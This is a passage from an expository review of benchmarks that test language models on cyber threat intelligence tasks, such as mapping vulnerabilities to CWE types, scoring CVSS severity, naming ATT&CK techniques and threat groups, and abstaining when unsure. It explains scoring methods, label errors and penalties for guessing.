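This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose that an analyst checks ChatGPT-4's answers with Llama3-70B. Their error rates on CTI-MCQ were *p* = 29.0% and *q* = 34.3%. If 0.55 is the ordinary correlation coefficient *r*, the share of questions that both get wrong is:

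both wrong = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)) ≈ 0.099 + 0.55 × 0.215 ≈ 0.218

Dividing this by ChatGPT-4's error rate shows that Llama3-70B also fails on about 75% of the questions that ChatGPT-4 gets wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, it would fail on only 34% of them.

When two models are both wrong, they may still choose different options, and their disagreement would alert the analyst. But if both choose the same tempting wrong option, the analyst may take their agreement as confirmation. The models' errors are correlated partly because some questions are harder than others, and perhaps partly because some gold labels are faulty. Still, agreement is likely to be least reliable on difficult questions, where an analyst most needs a check. Looking up the catalogue entry is safer because its accuracy does not depend on what either model remembers.

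### Questions from professional exams

Keppler and colleagues took a different approach in April 2026 and used questions that people had written for professional certificates. They collected these from public websites where users share exam questions. After removing duplicates and questions that relied on images or drag-and-drop, they checked all the answers by hand. CyberCertBench contains 437 questions in four sets:

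- 200 on Cisco networking, which covers general principles and widely used equipment
- 141 on Fortinet NSE, which covers the configuration of one company's security products
- 43 on Fortinet ICS/SCADA, which covers general concepts in the security of industrial systems
- 53 on ISA/IEC 62443, a series of formal standards for the security of industrial systems

Each model saw five example questions before the one it had to answer. Some questions have several correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose all of them and no others. These are some of the 45 models' results:

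| Model | Cisco | Fortinet NSE | Fortinet ICS/SCADA | ISA/IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 61.7% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 62.4% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 59.6% | 83.7% | 81.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.5% | 61.0% | 83.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 53.2% | 88.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 51.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 57.0% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 52.8% |

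Keppler and colleagues report that the best models reach the level of human experts in general networking and IT security. Their "human expert baseline" is 80%, a typical pass mark for certificates in these subjects, and no people took the test. The result therefore shows that the best models would pass, which is a lower standard than matching an experienced engineer.

The models did much worse on specialised knowledge. No model came close to 80% on Fortinet NSE, where the best score was 62.4%. Newer models improved little on this test. The score rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, compared with 18.5 points on Cisco. Keppler and colleagues think that the training text contains plenty of general IT knowledge but little product documentation. This explanation agrees with the findings on repetition and recall.

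The low Fortinet scores may also have other causes. Questions with several correct options are harder to guess correctly, and some of the shared answers may be wrong or apply to an old version of a product. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain despite their checks. However, the questions were publicly available, so some models may have seen them in training, which would make the scores too high.

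The two smallest sets have too few questions to separate models with similar scores. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on ISA/IEC 62443, with 43 correct answers out of 53, and one more mistake would have put it below 80%. The margin of error is about ten points in either direction. The apparent decline from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet is a difference of four questions.

Larger models usually did better, but improvements in training allowed small models to catch up with much larger predecessors. Qwen3 14B averaged 69.7% over the four sets, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with almost thirty times as many parameters.

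To separate the best models, Keppler and colleagues also made a harder version of the test. They removed every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which left 220 of the 437. The strongest models' scores fell relatively little, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 25 points. This filtering also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, since small models tend to miss those too. Ministral 3B's drop from 62% to 18% is partly a result of the filtering itself, because it was one of the three models whose answers were used to remove questions.

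Finally, they had GPT-5 describe what makes a question easy or hard. According to GPT-5, easy questions require single facts, while hard ones require vendor-specific commands or the precise terms of a standard. These descriptions were poor at predicting the difficulty of new questions. A model that used them to sort questions into three difficulty levels scored an average of 39.0%, against 33.3% for random guessing.

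### What a correct choice can show

A multiple-choice score includes correct guesses. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. GPT-4's 71.0% on CTI-MCQ would then correspond to a *k* of about 61%, and GPT-5's 92.0% on questions with five options to a *k* of 90%.

A model that doesn't know the answer can often do better than blind guessing, because the options contain clues. In one SECURE question, the model has to choose which protocol function to disable to prevent unauthorised device shutdowns. The options are DNP3 0x0D, HTTP GET, SMTP HELO and FTP LIST. The last three belong to protocols for web pages, email and file transfer, so anyone who knows this can find the answer by elimination without having heard of DNP3, which industrial systems use.

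AthenaBench's own sample question has a similar weakness. It describes the malware KONNI modifying ComSysApp, a Windows component, to load a malicious file, and the task is to choose the best way to contain the attack. A careful reader could answer correctly without knowing anything about KONNI, because only the correct option mentions ComSysApp. That option also includes blocking the malicious file, while the other four concern things such as browser passwords and the clipboard.

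GPT-5 wrote the questions in AthenaBench, helped to screen them and then took the test. Alam and colleagues concede that this may give it a "modest advantage". GPT-5 may find questions easier when they use its own phrasing and wrong options. The screening could also have raised its score, since people removed only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini Pro had missed.

If GPT-5 had missed all 279 removed questions and answered 92% of the remaining 3,600 correctly, it would have scored about 85% on the full set, so the removals added at most about seven points. The true effect is probably smaller, because Gemini Pro alone may have missed some of those questions. Removing them was also justified if they were ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in writing or screening the test, later scored 92.8%, slightly more than GPT-5.4, so a large advantage for OpenAI's models is unlikely.

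The main limitation of multiple-choice tests for security work is that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. An analyst who asks which group carried out an attack does not have a list of four candidates that is sure to include the right one. In AthenaBench, GPT-5 scored 92.0% on the multiple-choice test, 76.0% when it had to name the ATT&CK technique in a described attack, and 39.0% when it had to name the group behind one. The two naming tasks also require inference, so the difference is not due to the format alone. Giving models the same questions with and without the options would measure the format's effect directly.

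## Matching descriptions to weaknesses, severity scores, techniques and threat groups

Besides multiple-choice questions, CTIBench and AthenaBench contain tasks in which a model reads a description of a flaw or an attack and has to supply the official label or name without being given options. The correct answers come from the NVD, ATT&CK and published threat reports.

### Five tasks with official answers

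| Task | CTIBench (2024) | AthenaBench (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to weakness type | 1,000 vulnerabilities | 2,000 vulnerabilities |
| Vulnerability to severity | 1,000 vulnerabilities | 2,000 vulnerabilities |
| Behaviour to ATT&CK technique | 60 malware descriptions | 500 attack scenarios |
| Report to threat group | 50 reports | 100 reports |
| Attack to mitigation | – | 500 attack scenarios |

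In the weakness task, a model reads a CVE description and names the CWE type. Alam and colleagues explain it in CTIBench with an example from MITRE. The description of CVE-2018-15506 mentions an "XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack". An analyst can ignore the rest of the description, which is about what attackers could do with the flaw. Searching the CWE catalogue for the phrase leads the analyst to CWE-611, which has XXE as an alternative name, while the model has to remember the number.

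In the severity task, the model reads a similar description and gives the flaw's eight CVSS properties as a vector, a string of abbreviations such as AV:N for "attack vector: network". A program then calculates the score from the vector.

In CTIBench's technique task, the model reads a description of a piece of malware and has to name all the techniques the malware uses, with a list of technique numbers included in the prompt. One example is Janicab, a Mac trojan that records audio, takes screenshots, schedules a job to keep itself running and carries a valid Apple developer signature. Each of these corresponds to one technique, such as T1123, "Audio Capture". AthenaBench's version of the task provides no list, but the model has to name only one technique per question.

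For AthenaBench, Alam and colleagues had GPT-5 turn MITRE's description of each technique into a short attack scenario, so that models could not simply recognise MITRE's wording. In one scenario, an attacker stops a server's security software and changes its settings so that it will not scan after a restart. The answer is T1562, "Impair Defenses". The mitigation task uses similar scenarios, but the model has to name the countermeasures MITRE lists for the technique. For an attacker who schedules a malicious program with the Windows command "at", MITRE lists four, including M1026, "Privileged Account Management".

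In the threat group task, the model has to identify the attackers from a report that doesn't name them. GPT-5 rewrote AthenaBench's reports as lists of facts about what "they" did, and people checked the lists for giveaways such as "the Russian GRU hacking group". Strong clues can remain, such as the names of three malware families in a list about APT41, which used them. A model that remembers who uses those families hardly needs the other evidence.

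### Accuracy, F1 and "plausible" answers

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, works well when each question has a single answer. For lists of techniques or mitigations, the benchmarks use F1, which gives partial credit. It combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

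Suppose a model's output for Janicab lists audio capture, screen capture and one wrong technique. Two of the three answers are correct, so precision is 0.67. The output includes two of the four correct techniques, so recall is 0.50, and F1 is 0.57.

Scores depend heavily on the measure used. ChatGPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.64 on CTIBench's technique task in 2024. Berriche and colleagues later reported accuracy on the same task, and the much newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 5.0% and 8.3%, probably because one missing or extra technique makes a whole list wrong.

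CTIBench reports two scores for identifying threat groups. An answer is "correct" if it matches the expected group or one of its aliases, and "plausible" if it names a related group. The plausible score includes correct answers, so ChatGPT-4's 86% consists of 52% correct answers and 34% that named a related group. Alam and colleagues define a plausible answer as a reasonable one for a report that lacks the details to identify the group. However, their program only looks for a chain of aliases and related groups, of any length, between the answer and the expected group, and does not check the report. AthenaBench gives no credit for related groups.

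### Calculating a severity score

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, assigns a number to each possible value of a property. For a flaw that anyone can exploit over the network and that can do serious damage, like the one in FortiOS, the vector contains these values:

| Property | Value | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
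| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | – |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | High | 0.56 each |

Scope has no number of its own. It records whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, and a changed scope requires a different version of the formula. With an unchanged scope, CVSS 3.1 works as follows:

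1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915.
2. Multiply by 6.42 to get the impact: 5.873.
3. Calculate how easy the flaw is to exploit: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
4. Add the two results and round up to one decimal place: 9.760 becomes 9.8.

If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, privileges required changes from none to low, and its number falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Ease of exploitation falls to 2.835, the sum is 8.708, and the score is 8.8. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, so this change moves the flaw from critical to high. If the attacker needs an administrator's account, the number for privileges required is 0.27 and the score is 7.2.

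The right value is sometimes debatable. AthenaBench's sample question is about a flaw in AutoGPT, a program that runs AI agents. An attacker exploits it by proposing a change to the project's code on GitHub, which requires a GitHub account. The official vector still has "none" for privileges required, perhaps because anyone can open an account. An analyst who chose "low" would get a score of 8.8 instead of 9.8.

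Models also make mistakes in the arithmetic. Bhusal and colleagues gave seven models 100 finished vectors to score. ChatGPT-4 did best, with an average error of 0.81 points, and Mistral-7B did worst, with 1.82. Telling ChatGPT-4 to explain its steps cut its average error by 21%, to about 0.64, but explanations made the models up to 35 times slower on this task. The calculation requires no judgement about the flaw, and an ordinary program does it instantly and without error, so it makes sense to use a model only for the vector, as CTIBench and AthenaBench do.

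### What the severity percentage means

The benchmarks measure severity predictions by mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance between the predicted score and the official one. AthenaBench converts this distance into a percentage so that a higher figure is better, as in its other tasks:

severity accuracy = 1 − MAD ÷ 7.7

The official severity scores in the data run from 2.3 to 10, a range of 7.7 points. GPT-5's severity accuracy of 85.4% corresponds to an average error of about 1.1 points.

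AthenaBench's percentage reflects a model's average error, not the share of flaws it rates correctly. A model that missed every score by exactly one point would get 87.0%, more than GPT-5, even if it rated every 8.8 (high) as a 9.8 (critical). In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Phi-3.5-mini, a small general-purpose model, chose vectors that put only 43.5% of flaws in the right severity band (low, medium, high or critical). Its average error was 2.08 points, which would be 73.0% on AthenaBench's scale.

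### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, ChatGPT-4 was best or tied for best among the five models on every CTIBench task except severity. It identified 72.0% of weakness types and 52% of threat groups. Its average severity error was 1.31 points, compared with 1.09 for Gemini-1.5. Llama3-8B, the smallest model, identified 44.7% of weakness types and 28% of threat groups.

AthenaBench followed in 2025 with newer questions and results for twelve models. Berriche and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two rows show those models' results under the benchmark's original scoring.

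| Model | Techniques | Weaknesses | Threat groups | Mitigations (F1 × 100) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.8% | 63.1% | 31.0% | 15.1 | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 71.3% | 35.0% | 20.2 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 71.6% | 39.0% | 32.6 | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.6% | 65.1% | 30.0% | 13.4 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% | 28.4 | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.6% | 45.4% | 15.0% | 4.8 | 79.6% |
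| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 48.9% | 16.0% | 5.5 | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.4% | 54.1% | 17.0% | 7.0 | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4% | 42.8% | 24.0% | 3.6 | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.6% | 56.7% | 22.0% | 11.1 | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.4% | 60.0% | 26.0% | 11.1 | 70.1% |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 33.8% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 6.6 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 71.0% | 33.0% | 40.7 | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 73.7% | 47.0% | 60.1 | 88.6% |

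GPT-5 identified more than twice as many techniques as GPT-4 but was only slightly better at rating severity. Many differences between models don't show up in the severity results. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 79.6% on severity but identified 5.6% of the techniques.

GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on techniques. Two separate teams ran the tests, so different settings are a more likely reason than GPT-5 having written the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as GPT-5 without having written them. The six-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on threat groups is a difference of six reports and may be due to chance.

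Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model on all five tasks, but it failed to name the right threat group in more than half of the reports. Its largest lead was on mitigations, where its F1 was almost twice GPT-5's.

GPT-5's low score on mitigations seems odd given its 76.0% on techniques. The scenarios for both tasks come from the same ATT&CK data, so a model that recognised the technique and remembered MITRE's page for it would also know the mitigations. GPT-5 may often have recognised the technique without remembering the page.

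The instructions may also have lowered the scores. The published prompt requires exactly four mitigations. If MITRE lists only one, a model that includes it among its four has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. However, one of GPT-5's published answers contains a single mitigation, so the required number may have varied.

Training on the catalogues can raise these scores substantially. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on tasks from MITRE, NVD and similar sources, rewarding answers that a program could verify. Its F1 on mitigations rose from 6.7 to 42.1 and its severity score from 76.0% to 87.6%, both higher than GPT-5's. On weaknesses it reached 68.8%. The researchers chose which version of the model to test partly by its results on a sample of AthenaBench questions, which may have raised its scores slightly. A model this small is unlikely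 to know more about security in general than GPT-5, so these tasks must partly measure familiarity with how MITRE and NIST fill in their records.

### Models tend to overestimate severity

In CTIBench, all five models rated flaws too high more often than too low, and the two Llama models did so most. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* found the same tendency in a much larger test. Phi-3.5-mini, trained on vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023, gave a score of 9.8 to 20.0% of 36,325 vulnerabilities from 2024, while only 10.5% officially have that score. Only 48.7% of the flaws it rated critical were critical according to the NVD.

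A security team that fixed flaws in the order of these predictions would spend much of its time on less urgent ones. The paper recommends checking a predicted severity score of 9.8 before giving the flaw priority.

The model got the complete vector right for 48.8% of the flaws and made one mistake in another 25.5%. Of these single mistakes, 38% were in the privileges required. For example, the description of CVE-2024-0003 mentions a "malicious user" and an administrative service. The model rated the flaw as requiring no privileges, which gives a score of 9.8. NIST's score is 7.2, because the attacker needs high privileges.

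The models in CTIBench also had trouble with privileges, as well as scope and the impact on confidentiality and integrity. They did better on attack vector, attack complexity and user interaction. The trained Phi model got scope right more than 90% of the time, but privileges only 78.8% of the time. This suggests that a model can learn the conventions for scope from official records, but that privileges often depend on details missing from the description.

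When details are missing, models seem to assume what is typical of the weakness. The trained Phi model recognised only 11.4% of low-severity flaws, and its average error on them was 2.9 points. In one case, it gave a high score to a heap overflow, a type of memory error that is often serious, even though the description ended by saying that the danger was limited.

The effect of a description's length is less clear. On CTIBench's weakness task, four of the five models did best with descriptions of 54 to 69 words and worse with the longest ones. Alam and colleagues suggest that a long text can match several weaknesses. Severity errors also rose sharply for the longest descriptions. By contrast, the trained Phi model did worst on the shortest quarter of descriptions, choosing the right severity band 61.7% of the time, compared with about 74% in each of the two longest quarters. Its training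 may have taught it which parts of a long description matter.

### How far off the wrong names are

A wrong identifier can be made up, belong to an unrelated entry, or belong to an entry closely related to the right one. CTIBench and AthenaBench do not report how many wrong identifiers were made up, but there is some evidence about confusion between closely related entries.

Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, trained a small classifier with 125 million parameters to match vulnerability descriptions to weaknesses. It chose from a fixed list of 205 weakness types, so it could not invent a type. It answered 75.6% of CTIBench's weakness-matching questions correctly. In 109 of its 244 wrong answers, it chose a broader or narrower type of the same weakness. If these counted as correct, its score would be 86.5%.

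For example, when the official answer was CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), the classifier was right only 24.2% of the time, mostly because it chose CWE-121 or CWE-122, which cover overflows in particular parts of memory. MITRE prefers these narrower types where they fit, so the classifier lost points for answers that may have been more precise than the official ones.

CTIBench's two scores for threat groups allow a similar split. Of ChatGPT-4's 24 wrong answers, 17 named a related group, compared with four of Llama3-8B's 36. At least for the stronger model, this fits the prediction that wrong answers tend to resemble the right ones, but it does not show that models choose the more familiar group. Because CTIBench counts groups as related through chains of any length, some wrong answers may also look closer to the right ones than they are.

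CTIBench can rate an answer as plausible even when the reasoning behind it is as weak as that behind a wrong answer. ChatGPT-4 mistook MuddyWater for APT35. Both groups come from Iran, target the Middle East and North America, and attack in several stages. Many other groups share some of these traits, so this is the same kind of mistake as taking APT41 for APT29. CTIBench counts the first answer as plausible because MuddyWater and APT35 are related, and the second as wrong because APT41 and APT29 are not. Both answers would mislead an analyst who needed the attackers' name.

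Newer models identify threat groups much more accurately on CTIBench than on AthenaBench. Berriche and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 named the right group for 74% of CTIBench's reports, even without credit for related groups, but for only 33% of AthenaBench's cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86% and 47%. AthenaBench's short lists contain less information than full reports. CTIBench's reports have also been public since 2024 or earlier, so the newer models may have been trained on the originals, which include the groups' names.

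### Records newer than the training cutoff

Alam and colleagues tested how much the models' results depended on memory. CTIBench's main questions on matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses come from 2024, after the training cutoffs of all five models. The researchers added a second set of older vulnerabilities, which the models might have seen in training. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the older set, so memorised labels are unlikely to have raised their scores much.

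The older questions may be harder. Mosievskiy trained the small classifier on records from both periods, excluding those in the benchmark, and it also did worse on the older set (71.8% against 75.6%). A comparison of old and new questions therefore needs a reference model trained equally well on both periods.

Four of the five models identified techniques better for malware from before their training cutoffs, but the differences were mostly small. ChatGPT-4's F1 was 0.65 for malware from before its cutoff and 0.62 for newer malware. Gemini-1.5 did better on newer malware, with an F1 of 0.53 compared with 0.44 for older malware.

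ChatGPT-4's scores before and after its cutoff differed most on threat groups. It identified 18 of the 31 groups in reports from before the cutoff (58%) and 8 of the 19 in later reports (42%). Alam and colleagues take the results on this task as a sign that memory helps to some extent. That makes sense, because a CVE description often reveals the weakness, whereas identifying a group from a report without names requires knowing the group's history. But with so few reports, a gap of 16 points could easily be due to chance, and Gemini-1.5 and Llama3-8B both named the correct group more often in reports from after their cutoffs than in earlier ones.

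Any fixed set of questions eventually becomes older than the models it tests, so AthenaBench uses a program that fetches new records from the NVD and ATT&CK for any period the tester chooses. The published version uses vulnerabilities from January to July 2025. The program removes duplicates and very short descriptions, and for the weakness task it keeps only vulnerabilities with exactly one CWE label.

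For techniques and mitigations, the program selects ATT&CK entries that MITRE created or modified between January 2024 and July 2025. A modified entry may describe an old technique that a model already knows well, since MITRE may have changed only a sentence. Including only newly created techniques would test new knowledge more strictly but leave fewer questions.

Each refresh can also change how hard the questions are, so a fair comparison requires running older models on the new set too.

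Official labels for new vulnerabilities will also be harder to find. Until April 2026, NIST added a severity score and weakness type to nearly every CVE. It now does so only for priority cases, such as vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and those in software the US government uses. Future versions of AthenaBench will have to rely more on labels from software makers or test models on an unrepresentative set of flaws. Security teams will also have more reason to let models fill in missing labels, even though there will be fewer official labels to check the results against.

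### Why weakness mapping stayed near 72%

On AthenaBench's weakness task in 2025, GPT-5 scored 71.6%, 8.5 points higher than GPT-4's 63.1%. GPT-4 had scored 72.0% on CTIBench's weakness task in 2024, but that score is not directly comparable with GPT-5's because the two benchmarks use different questions.

Progress slowed after that first gain. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored between 71.0% and 71.6% on AthenaBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 73.7%. On CTIBench, GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.5%, only slightly above GPT-4's score from two years earlier.

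Much simpler systems come close to these results. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* includes a method that uses only the words and word pairs in a description. It chose the official weakness type for 67.2% of the vulnerabilities from 2024, compared with 70.9% for the trained Phi model. If counting words works almost as well as a leading language model, the remaining questions probably require something that neither can get from the description.

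The official labels may be inconsistent. Mosievskiy had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose weakness types for 244,866 vulnerabilities that already had an NVD label. The two labels were identical in 73.1% of cases, and they matched in 84.5% if broader and narrower types of the same weakness are counted.

Mosievskiy then reviewed 100 of the disagreements:

| Judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Claude's label clearly more accurate | 72 |
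| Both labels acceptable | 16 |
| Unclear | 9 |
| NVD's label clearly more accurate | 3 |

These figures give a rough estimate of the highest score to expect. If the labels are right wherever Claude and the NVD agree, and the 100 cases are typical of the rest, a perfect analyst would match the NVD in 73.1% of all cases plus at least 3% of the remaining 26.9%, or about 74% in total. If the analyst also happened to choose the NVD's label in every acceptable or unclear case, the total would be about 81%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already score at the lower end of this range on CTIBench.

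The estimate may well be too favourable to Claude, because it depends on the judgement of one person who was not a CWE specialist, could read Claude's reasoning and had used Claude's labels to train the classifier.

Some systems have scored higher than the leading general models. In tests by Berriche and colleagues, RedSage-Qwen3, a security model with 8 billion parameters, reached 78.0% on CTIBench. Mosievskiy estimates from a published chart that Google's Sec-Gemini reached about 86%, possibly with the help of CWE descriptions that it could look up. These higher scores may mean that the systems are better at identifying weaknesses, or that they have learned which labels the NVD tends to use.

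### Model errors and doubtful labels

A model's answer can differ from the official label without being wrong. CVE-2024-0204, for example, lets attackers bypass the login of GoAnywhere MFT, a file transfer program. The trained Phi model chose CWE-287, "Improper Authentication". The NVD lists CWE-425, "Direct Request", meaning that attackers can open a protected page by going straight to its address. Both labels fit the flaw, but the NVD's describes how the attack works.

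Severity scores are uncertain too. The researchers who trained the Phi model acknowledge that NVD analysts disagree about vectors, that organisations give the same flaw different scores, and that NIST sometimes revises its labels. Berriche and colleagues also confirmed errors in the gold labels of several security benchmarks. Judging a model fairly would also require knowing how often two experienced analysts choose the same weakness type or vector, which these findings don't measure. A model that got 75% of weakness types right would be doing as well as experts if they agreed on only 75% of them, but if they agreed on 95%, expert disagreement would not explain most of the model's errors.

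Disagreement among analysts can't easily explain why models overestimate severity. If the official labels were merely inconsistent, models should rate flaws too low about as often as too high. The Phi model trained on the NVD's own labels still scored flaws 0.33 points too high on average. Its training should have taught it that a short description of a serious-sounding weakness often omits something that limits the danger.

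The answer key for the mitigation task is also questionable because MITRE's lists omit some sensible defences. In one AthenaBench scenario, an intruder plugs a small remote-control device into a computer and operates it over the network. GPT-5 recommended M1030, "Network Segmentation", so that the intruder could not reach the device. MITRE's answer is M1034, "Limit Hardware Installation", which GPT-5 found when it could search the web. Blocking unknown hardware is more direct, but segmenting the network could also have stopped this attack, and GPT-5 got no credit for it.

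## Questions a model should decline to answer

The usual scores for naming weaknesses, techniques and threat groups count a wrong answer the same as no answer, though a wrong answer can do an analyst more harm. An analyst who learns that the model cannot identify the group behind an attack keeps looking, but one who is wrongly told it was APT29 may search the logs for the wrong methods.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

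Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess therefore never lowers the score, and if the model has a probability *p* of being right, it adds *p* points on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the versions that guess.

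Accuracy scores favor models that guess over models that abstain. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both can answer 60 correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60%. The other picks at random on those 40, gets ten more right on average and scores 70%, with 30 wrong answers. The multiple-choice questions in SECURE have this problem. Bhusal and colleagues told the models to return "X" if they did not know the answer, but an accuracy score gives an X no more credit than a wrong letter.

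A penalty for wrong answers removes the advantage of guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns zero. Answering is then worth, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance, it loses 0.2 points on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), so it should abstain. In the test of 100 questions, the cautious model still scores 60 points, while the model that guesses scores 70 − 90 = −20.

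A security team could base the penalty for a wrong answer on its own losses. If following up a wrong group name wastes nine times what a right one saves, the penalty should be nine times the credit for a right answer, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call an "open rubric" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model that can read the penalty can guess when wrong answers lose no points and be more cautious when they do. Hiding the penalty favours models that happen to be about as cautious as the scoring requires.

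### Whether models respond to a penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, a general benchmark. They also tried a simple check: a model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. These are the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

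| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by two thirds but also lowered its accuracy by ten points, and a ranking by accuracy would reflect only that drop. When the question stated a one-point penalty and the scoring applied it, all four models scored higher with the check than without it. GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

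The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Other researchers found that models respond even less to penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes leading models as effectively "penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models rarely abstained even when an error lost them ten points or more, and their scores on two sets of very hard questions, HLE and GPQA, became strongly negative. Telling models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. HLE and GPQA questions are much harder than SimpleQA's, which may partly explain why studies disagree about whether models adjust at all.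 In both sets of results, models answered too often when errors were heavily penalized.

Developers can build the penalty into training instead. *Honesty over Accuracy* did this with logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, giving one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong one. Models trained with different penalties learned to take different amounts of risk. However, models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to handle several. This is a problem for the open rubric, which is appealing because one model could do well at every threshold.

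Such training can also go too far, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). If a model starts by answering nearly everything, a harsh penalty makes it lose points on average, so training lowers its general tendency to answer. As that tendency approaches zero, two corrective effects weaken: the reward for answering questions it knows, and the part of training that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The model then drifts towards answering nothing and may stay there for a very long time. The successful runs in *Honesty over Accuracy* show that this outcome is avoidable, but developers have to watch for it.

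Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. People seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that abstains well under an open rubric may still guess in ordinary use. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained also doesn't account for tentative answers or for errors of different sizes. In security work, confusing CWE-787 with the narrower CWE-121 is a much smaller mistake than inventing a weakness number, and "probably an Iranian group" could be a useful reply to an analyst who should not yet act on a specific name.

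### The same statements with and without the record

SECURE tests abstention on security questions directly, using true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities newer than the models. GPT-4o wrote the statements in 2024. One false statement is that CVE-2024-0011 allows an attacker to run arbitrary code, and one true statement is that exploiting CVE-2024-0017 requires action by a user. Human checkers removed 32 unusable statements and corrected 22, leaving 466.

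Each model was tested on the statements once with the official CVE record (the KCV set) and once without it (the VOOD set). In VOOD, the only correct response is to abstain.

| Model (2024) | Right with the record (KCV) | Abstained without it (VOOD) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemini-Pro | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.8% | 56.4% |
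| Llama3-70B | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 8.4% |

ChatGPT-3.5 abstained on only about 39 of the 466 statements and judged the rest without a basis. Its KCV score does not reveal this problem, since it is close to Mixtral-8x7B's. Llama3-70B was slightly better than Llama3-8B at reading the records but abstained half as often. Models with more knowledge and better reading ability were evidently no more likely to recognize when they lacked the facts.

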